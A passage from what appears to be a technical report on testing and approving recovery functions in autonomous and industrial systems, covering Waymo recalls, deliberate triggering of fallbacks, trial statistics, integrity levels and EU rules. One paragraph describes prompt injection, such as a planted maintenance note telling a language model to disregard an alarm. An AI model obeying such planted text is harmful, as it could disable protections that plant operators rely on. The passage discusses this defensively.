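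Designers can reduce r by staggering the responses or by limiting how many machines may stop in one area. But a limit transfers risk to the machines that have to keep going, and nobody can reasonably order a generator to stay connected until it is damaged. For the grid, a better option is to leave a wider gap between the normal voltage range and the limits that protect the equipment.

### Leaving a stop too early

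After the power cut, Waymo had reason to make its cars wait less, but other incidents show the danger of making them wait too little. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The filing also mentions features designed to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These features may have conflicted with the requirement to stay stopped.

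Waymo had installed corrected software across its fleet by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining a year later whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo reported no collisions in its filing.

In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls on the same day, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that "failed to stay stopped" for police directing traffic by hand at junctions (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This suggests the same kind of error as with the school buses. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and for now Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways.

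A car that has stopped correctly needs a condition for moving again that is tied to the reason it stopped. It should wait until a school bus has turned off its lights and pulled in its stop arm, or until a police officer signals it to go. A gap in traffic or a fixed wait is not enough. The car can get stuck if it cannot see the stop arm or interpret the officer's signal, so it also needs help that arrives quickly. The Cruise car had almost no condition for moving again, and its first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second.

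None of this shows which part of Waymo's software made the errors, or whether that part was learned. A learned policy could easily develop the same fault if its training rewarded progress and included few long stops.

### Triggering a fallback on purpose

An attacker may want to trigger an autonomous system's safety response, although research on recovering from sensor attacks mostly assumes that the attacker wants to push the system into danger. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped as designed, and the protesters needed no access to the software.

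False data can also trigger an unnecessary intervention in a drone or an industrial plant. A drone that lands when it detects a fire will also land if someone feeds it a false image of one. A more sensitive detector is easier to fool this way because a smaller disturbance will set it off.

Repeated false alarms can also weaken the protection. In the previous section's alarm example, an attacker who added 100 false alarms per 1,000 hours would reduce the chance that any one alarm is real from 8.7% to less than 0.9%, and raise the break-even harm tenfold, to about $2.3 million. Operators who respond by ignoring alarms or raising the threshold will be less prepared for a real fault.

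Language models add another route to harm because they can treat text they read as an instruction. A model that helps with recovery may read maintenance notes, alarm messages or signs in a camera image, all of which someone else may have written. For example, someone could write in a maintenance note that the model should disregard a low-level alarm. Telling the model to ignore such instructions helps, but not reliably enough to be the only protection.

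Independent sensors make it harder to cause a false trigger. An attacker who can imitate a fire on camera may not also be able to raise a temperature reading. The sensors need to work on different physical principles and send their data by different routes, since an intruder on a shared network could alter both readings. The equivalent for a language model is to require a trusted measurement before any action, much as the ADMIT gates do, so that a sentence in a document is never enough evidence.

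Limiting a model's authority reduces the damage when a deception succeeds. If the model can only choose from a short list of actions, an attacker who fully controls it can do no more than the worst action allows. Engineers should therefore judge each action by what would happen if the model chose it at the wrong moment. They should also limit how often the model can act, because MCAS caused harm by acting repeatedly. This limit should not apply to the independent protective equipment, or an attacker could use up the allowed actions and then cause a real emergency.

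Separate networks keep an intruder who reaches the model away from the equipment. A one-way link can send measurements to the model and carry nothing back, which is enough if the model only advises. A model that acts needs a return path, which engineers can restrict to a few permitted commands that a separate device checks. The safety instrumented system should accept no commands from the model. In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its networks and tried to install their own code. The safety system shut the plant down, apparently because the code contained an error.

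## Testing and approving a recovery function

Approving a recovery function (the whole chain from detecting an anomaly to acting on it) takes more specific evidence than a safety analysis or a record of miles driven. Boeing had analysed the safety of MCAS before the 737 MAX carried passengers, and Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles before one of them dragged a pedestrian. An assessor has to compare what happens to the controlled system when the function acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

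### Comparing each run with doing nothing

In a simulator, a tester can easily compare how the plant behaves with and without the recovery function. The tester starts two runs with the same fault and the same random disturbances, and lets the recovery function act in only one of them. The ordinary controllers and interlocks stay on in both. The tester might repeat this for 100 recoverable faults, counting a run as a success if the plant reaches its recovery region without a trip.

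| | Success with the function | Failure with the function |
|---|---|---|
| Success if left alone | 27 | 3 |
| Failure if left alone | 56 | 14 |

The plant recovers in 83 of 100 runs with the function and would have recovered in 30 without it. The function rescued 56 of the 70 runs that would otherwise have failed (80%), but caused 3 of the other 30 to fail (10%). Most operators would prefer a function that rescued 53 runs and caused no failures, even though it would also end with 83 successes.

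An assessor needs at least five measures, because a poor function can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | Calculation | How a poor function could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Runs rescued, as a share of recoverable faults that end badly without help | The tester reclassifies its failures as unrecoverable |
| Harm rate | Interventions that end worse than doing nothing, as a share of all interventions | It makes many trivial interventions |
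| Needless interventions | Interventions with no fault present, per 1,000 hours | It hardly ever acts |
| Time to safety | Time from the start of the fault to the recovery region | The average leaves out failed runs |
| Correct escalation | Runs handed to a person in time, as a share of faults that no available action can fix | It escalates everything |

Before the test, the tester should decide which faults are recoverable, for example by searching the simulator for any sequence of permitted commands that returns the system to a safe state. Such a search can miss a working sequence, so a fault labelled "unrecoverable" may still be recoverable.

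Average time to safety can mislead because it leaves out runs that never reach safety. A function that recovers from only the six easiest of ten faults, in an average of 20 seconds, would score better than one that recovers from all ten in an average of 40 seconds. A fairer measure is the share of all runs that reach safety before their deadline, counting the time the software spends computing.

Detection accuracy measures only the first step of recovery. If a function detects 95% of faults, picks a suitable action for 80% of those, and completes 90% of those actions in time, it recovers from about 68% of faults. The share of proposed actions that are accepted is even less informative, because a proposer that always recommended no action would pass nearly every rule check, and a validator that shares the proposer's mistakes will accept them.

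### Fault injection and its blind spot

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and recording the response. In software, a tester can overwrite a sensor reading or freeze a valve. On hardware, the tester can unplug a cable or block a pipe. The result depends on the size of the fault, when it starts and what the plant is doing at the time, so the number of cases grows quickly. A plant with 20 components, three kinds of fault for each, five sizes and four operating modes has 1,200 single-fault cases. Pairs of faults in different components add another 171,000 cases, which would take about four months to run at one minute each.

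Simulation is the only practical way to cover so many cases, but it can't reveal errors that the simulator shares with the recovery function. Later tests depend less on the simulator. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends starting with quick, simplified tests and then using more realistic equipment outside production. This includes hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real controller runs against a simulated plant. These tests expose late messages, wrong units and overloaded processors, but they still rely on simulated pipes and valves.

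Tests on the real plant include the actual physics, but operators will allow only faults they are sure the plant can survive, and they allow few tests. The TCV ramp-down experiment, for example, had nine pulses.

None of these methods tests a fault that nobody thought to inject. The engineers who choose the faults have often designed the recovery function too, so they may overlook the same faults in both. A separate team can write the tests, or the developers can withhold a whole class of faults from training and then test the function on it. Withholding a class tests generalisation better than changing the size of familiar faults, although somebody still has to think of that class.

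Plant records give a rough idea of how much a list misses. An estimator due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the chance that the next event will be of a new type at

(number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of events).

If a plant has recorded 200 anomalies, and 12 types occurred only once, about 6% of future anomalies will be of a type missing from the records. Suppose the tester injects only recorded types and shows that the function fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 anomalies of those types. The overall failure rate could still be as high as 6.1%, because the tests don't cover the other 6% of anomalies. Adding imagined faults to the tests should leave fewer anomalies uncovered, but nobody can calculate how many fewer.

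### Recording proposals without carrying them out

A recovery function can also run on the live plant with its output disconnected, which engineers often call shadow mode. The function receives the real readings and records what it would have done, while the operators run the plant as usual. This exposes it to worn sensors, unusual operating modes and maintenance work that a simulator leaves out, and lets engineers measure the delay before each proposed action.

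Shadow mode works well for measuring needless interventions. At the rates from the earlier example (ten false alarms and one real fault per 1,000 hours), a year of operation yields about 88 false alarms but only nine faults. Collecting 300 faults would take one plant 34 years, or 34 similar plants one year.

A trial in which the function only proposes actions while operators control the plant can't show whether a proposal would have worked. Once the operators do something different, the function's later proposals respond to the state that their action produced. A function that would have emptied a drum through a series of small mistakes may therefore appear to have made only one. A simulator can estimate what would have happened after the first mistake, though its accuracy is uncertain. Operators shouldn't see the proposals during the trial, because their actions would then no longer be an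 independent comparison.

The next step is usually to give the function limited authority over actions that do little harm if wrong and are easy to reverse. Shadow-mode results can justify this step because they show how often the function would act, but they are weak evidence for giving it control in a rare emergency.

### How much a clean record proves

If a function fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

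p ≈ 3/n.

Twenty clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 15% (13.9% by the exact formula). Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. The number rises to about 4,700 trials if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

A perfect score on all 20 of OperAItor's scenarios would have been compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%, even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real faults. In the mixing-module tests, GPT-4.1-mini handled a failed pump in all ten trials. That result puts its failure rate on that fault below about 26%, but provides very little evidence about other faults.

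The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one fault 3,000 times with slightly different noise doesn't produce independent trials, and a list made up mostly of easy faults doesn't resemble real use. The rule also assumes that the result wasn't chosen because it was the best of several. A function that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 20 trials in a test. If a developer tests ten such functions independently and publishes the best record, the chance that it shows no failures is about 40%.

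### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related control equipment, grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The level depends on the average probability that the function fails when needed if the plant needs it no more than once a year, and on the hourly rate of dangerous failures if it is in frequent or continuous use. The table gives the weakest performance each level allows and the failure-free experience needed to show that performance with 95% confidence.

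| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Demonstrating even safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest level, for a function in continuous use takes 34 years of failure-free operation on one machine. For a function used only on demand, twenty failure-free trials are too few to demonstrate SIL 1.

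To show that a system meets a safety integrity level (SIL), engineers normally calculate hardware failure rates from the parts, add redundancy, and follow prescribed methods for designing and checking the software, rather than counting trials. The software methods exist because software faults are systematic, meaning that the same input in the same state produces the same mistake every time. A trained network has systematic faults too, but it has no line-by-line specification for a reviewer to check, so an assessor has to rely more on trials. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among software techniques and marks it as not recommended for SIL 2 and above.

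### The argument for a learned proposer behind a protective layer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Britain's defence research laboratory, covering autonomous systems with learned components. The templates connect each claim to its evidence and record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the claim. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the function caused a trip. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without suggesting that it is false, such as tests that covered too few operating modes.

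The templates also require a separate justification for each step in the reasoning. The weakest step is often the one from "it works on the digital twin" to "it works on the plant", where the engineer has to argue that the two behave alike in the ways that matter.

Suppose a plant has an emergency every two years on average, and its conventional trip system fails on 1 demand in 100. With no credit for the learned proposer, the accident rate is

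0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year,

or one accident in 200 years. If that is acceptable, the safety case doesn't have to show that the proposer ever recovers the plant. It has to show that

- the trip system works without the proposer;
- the proposer cannot change or bypass the trip system;
- the proposer cannot create a hazard that the trips don't cover;
- the proposer causes few additional demands on the trips.

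The effect of a proposer's mistakes on the trip demand rate is easy to overlook. If they cause one extra demand a year, the accident rate rises to 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.015 a year, or one accident in 67 years, even though the trip system works as designed. A few years of limited operation could provide evidence about the demand rate, because demands are fairly frequent.

The multiplication also assumes that the emergency and the failure of the trip are independent. If 2% of emergencies came from a fault that also disables the trip, such as a hydrogen vent that can't open, those alone would cause an accident every 100 years.

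Without the trip system, the learned function is the last line of defence, so the safety case must state how often the function fails. To match one accident in 200 years, it may fail in at most 1 emergency in 100. Showing this takes about 300 representative trials without a failure, plus an argument about faults that nobody injected. After only 20 such trials, the true rate could still be one accident every 14 years. After any retraining, the old trials might no longer count. With the trips in place, retraining matters much less, as long as the proposer's authority stays the same.

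### Standards for independent protection and for AI

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants. Its 2016 edition requires the ordinary control system to be separate from the safety instrumented system, as far as needed to keep the protective function intact. It also allows engineers to assume that an ordinary control system, used as a protective layer, reduces the accident rate by a factor of ten at most, unless they build it to the standard's safety requirements.

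If an assessor treated the learned proposer as such a layer, the strongest claim allowed would be that it fails in 1 emergency in 10. That would cut the example's accident rate to one in 2,000 years, and about 30 trials without a failure would support the claim statistically. But the proposer would also have to be independent of the trip system and of whatever caused the emergency, so it could not, for example, rely on the faulty pressure sensor.

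ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. A learned model that proposes recovery actions falls under conventional protection if an ordinary trip system guards the equipment, but counts as AI inside the safety function if it is the last line of defence. As a technical report, the document describes methods and risks but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could certify against. BSI, the British standards body, says a series of technical specifications with the same scope, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will follow. Voting on a committee draft from that series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

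### European rules in late 2026

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires that control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. A recovery policy that generates its own escape route would have to keep the machine within that space.

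The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need assessment by an independent body. One is safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function. The wording plainly covers a component that keeps learning after sale, but it is less clear whether it covers a network whose training ended in the factory.

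Manufacturers usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, which the law presumes to be sufficient. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reports that the Commission expected to publish the first list of these standards under the new regulation before the end of 2026, and that most would be existing standards. Standards bodies were originally due to adopt a set of priority standards by January 2026, including new ones for self-evolving machinery, but they missed the deadline for some of them. Makers of learned safety components may therefore have to meet the requirements without a harmonised standard to follow.

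The EU's AI Act treats some safety components as high-risk and sets requirements for their data, documentation, human oversight and risk management. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to protect people or property from harm, or if its failure would endanger them. Software doesn't count if it is used only for convenience, automation or optimisation and doesn't affect safety.

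Most recovery functions would meet this definition because their purpose is to prevent harm. But the provider states the intended purpose, so a vendor might describe the same software as a tool for avoiding downtime. The clause about failure makes it harder to avoid the definition this way, though the vendor could argue that a conventional trip system makes the failure harmless. How authorities will treat that argument is unknown. A safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment on health and safety grounds, so the Machinery Regulation's list matters too.

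The amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, and few of the AI-specific duties apply yet.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in the AI Act, including safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply |
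| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in other regulated products, and the AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation |

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking fails to detect a colleague, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Each is right about a different period. The law requires a consistent level of protection by August 2028, but until then manufacturers can choose whether to follow the AI Act's standards.

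Cars and aircraft follow their own rules. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for these sectors, so those requirements will affect recovery functions in cars and aircraft gradually.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but it is stricter than the European texts. It advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. It also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop.

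Under this advice, a language model could propose changes to a plant's targets for an operator to approve, but it could not replace a trip. The guidance is harder to apply when a recovery leaves no time for a person to act, although it acknowledges that some local controllers already run small predictive models, including for keeping equipment in a known safe state. For these fast recoveries, engineers could meet the aim of human control by approving the permitted actions and limits in advance.

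Several of its recommendations apply to approval. Owners should first check whether an established technique would do the job, as a five-entry table would have done for the mixing module, and compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. They should also set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional control, and add the AI's failures to their existing safety procedures. A tester can inject those failures like any others, by cutting off the model's server or delaying its answers, and check that the plant stays safe without the model.
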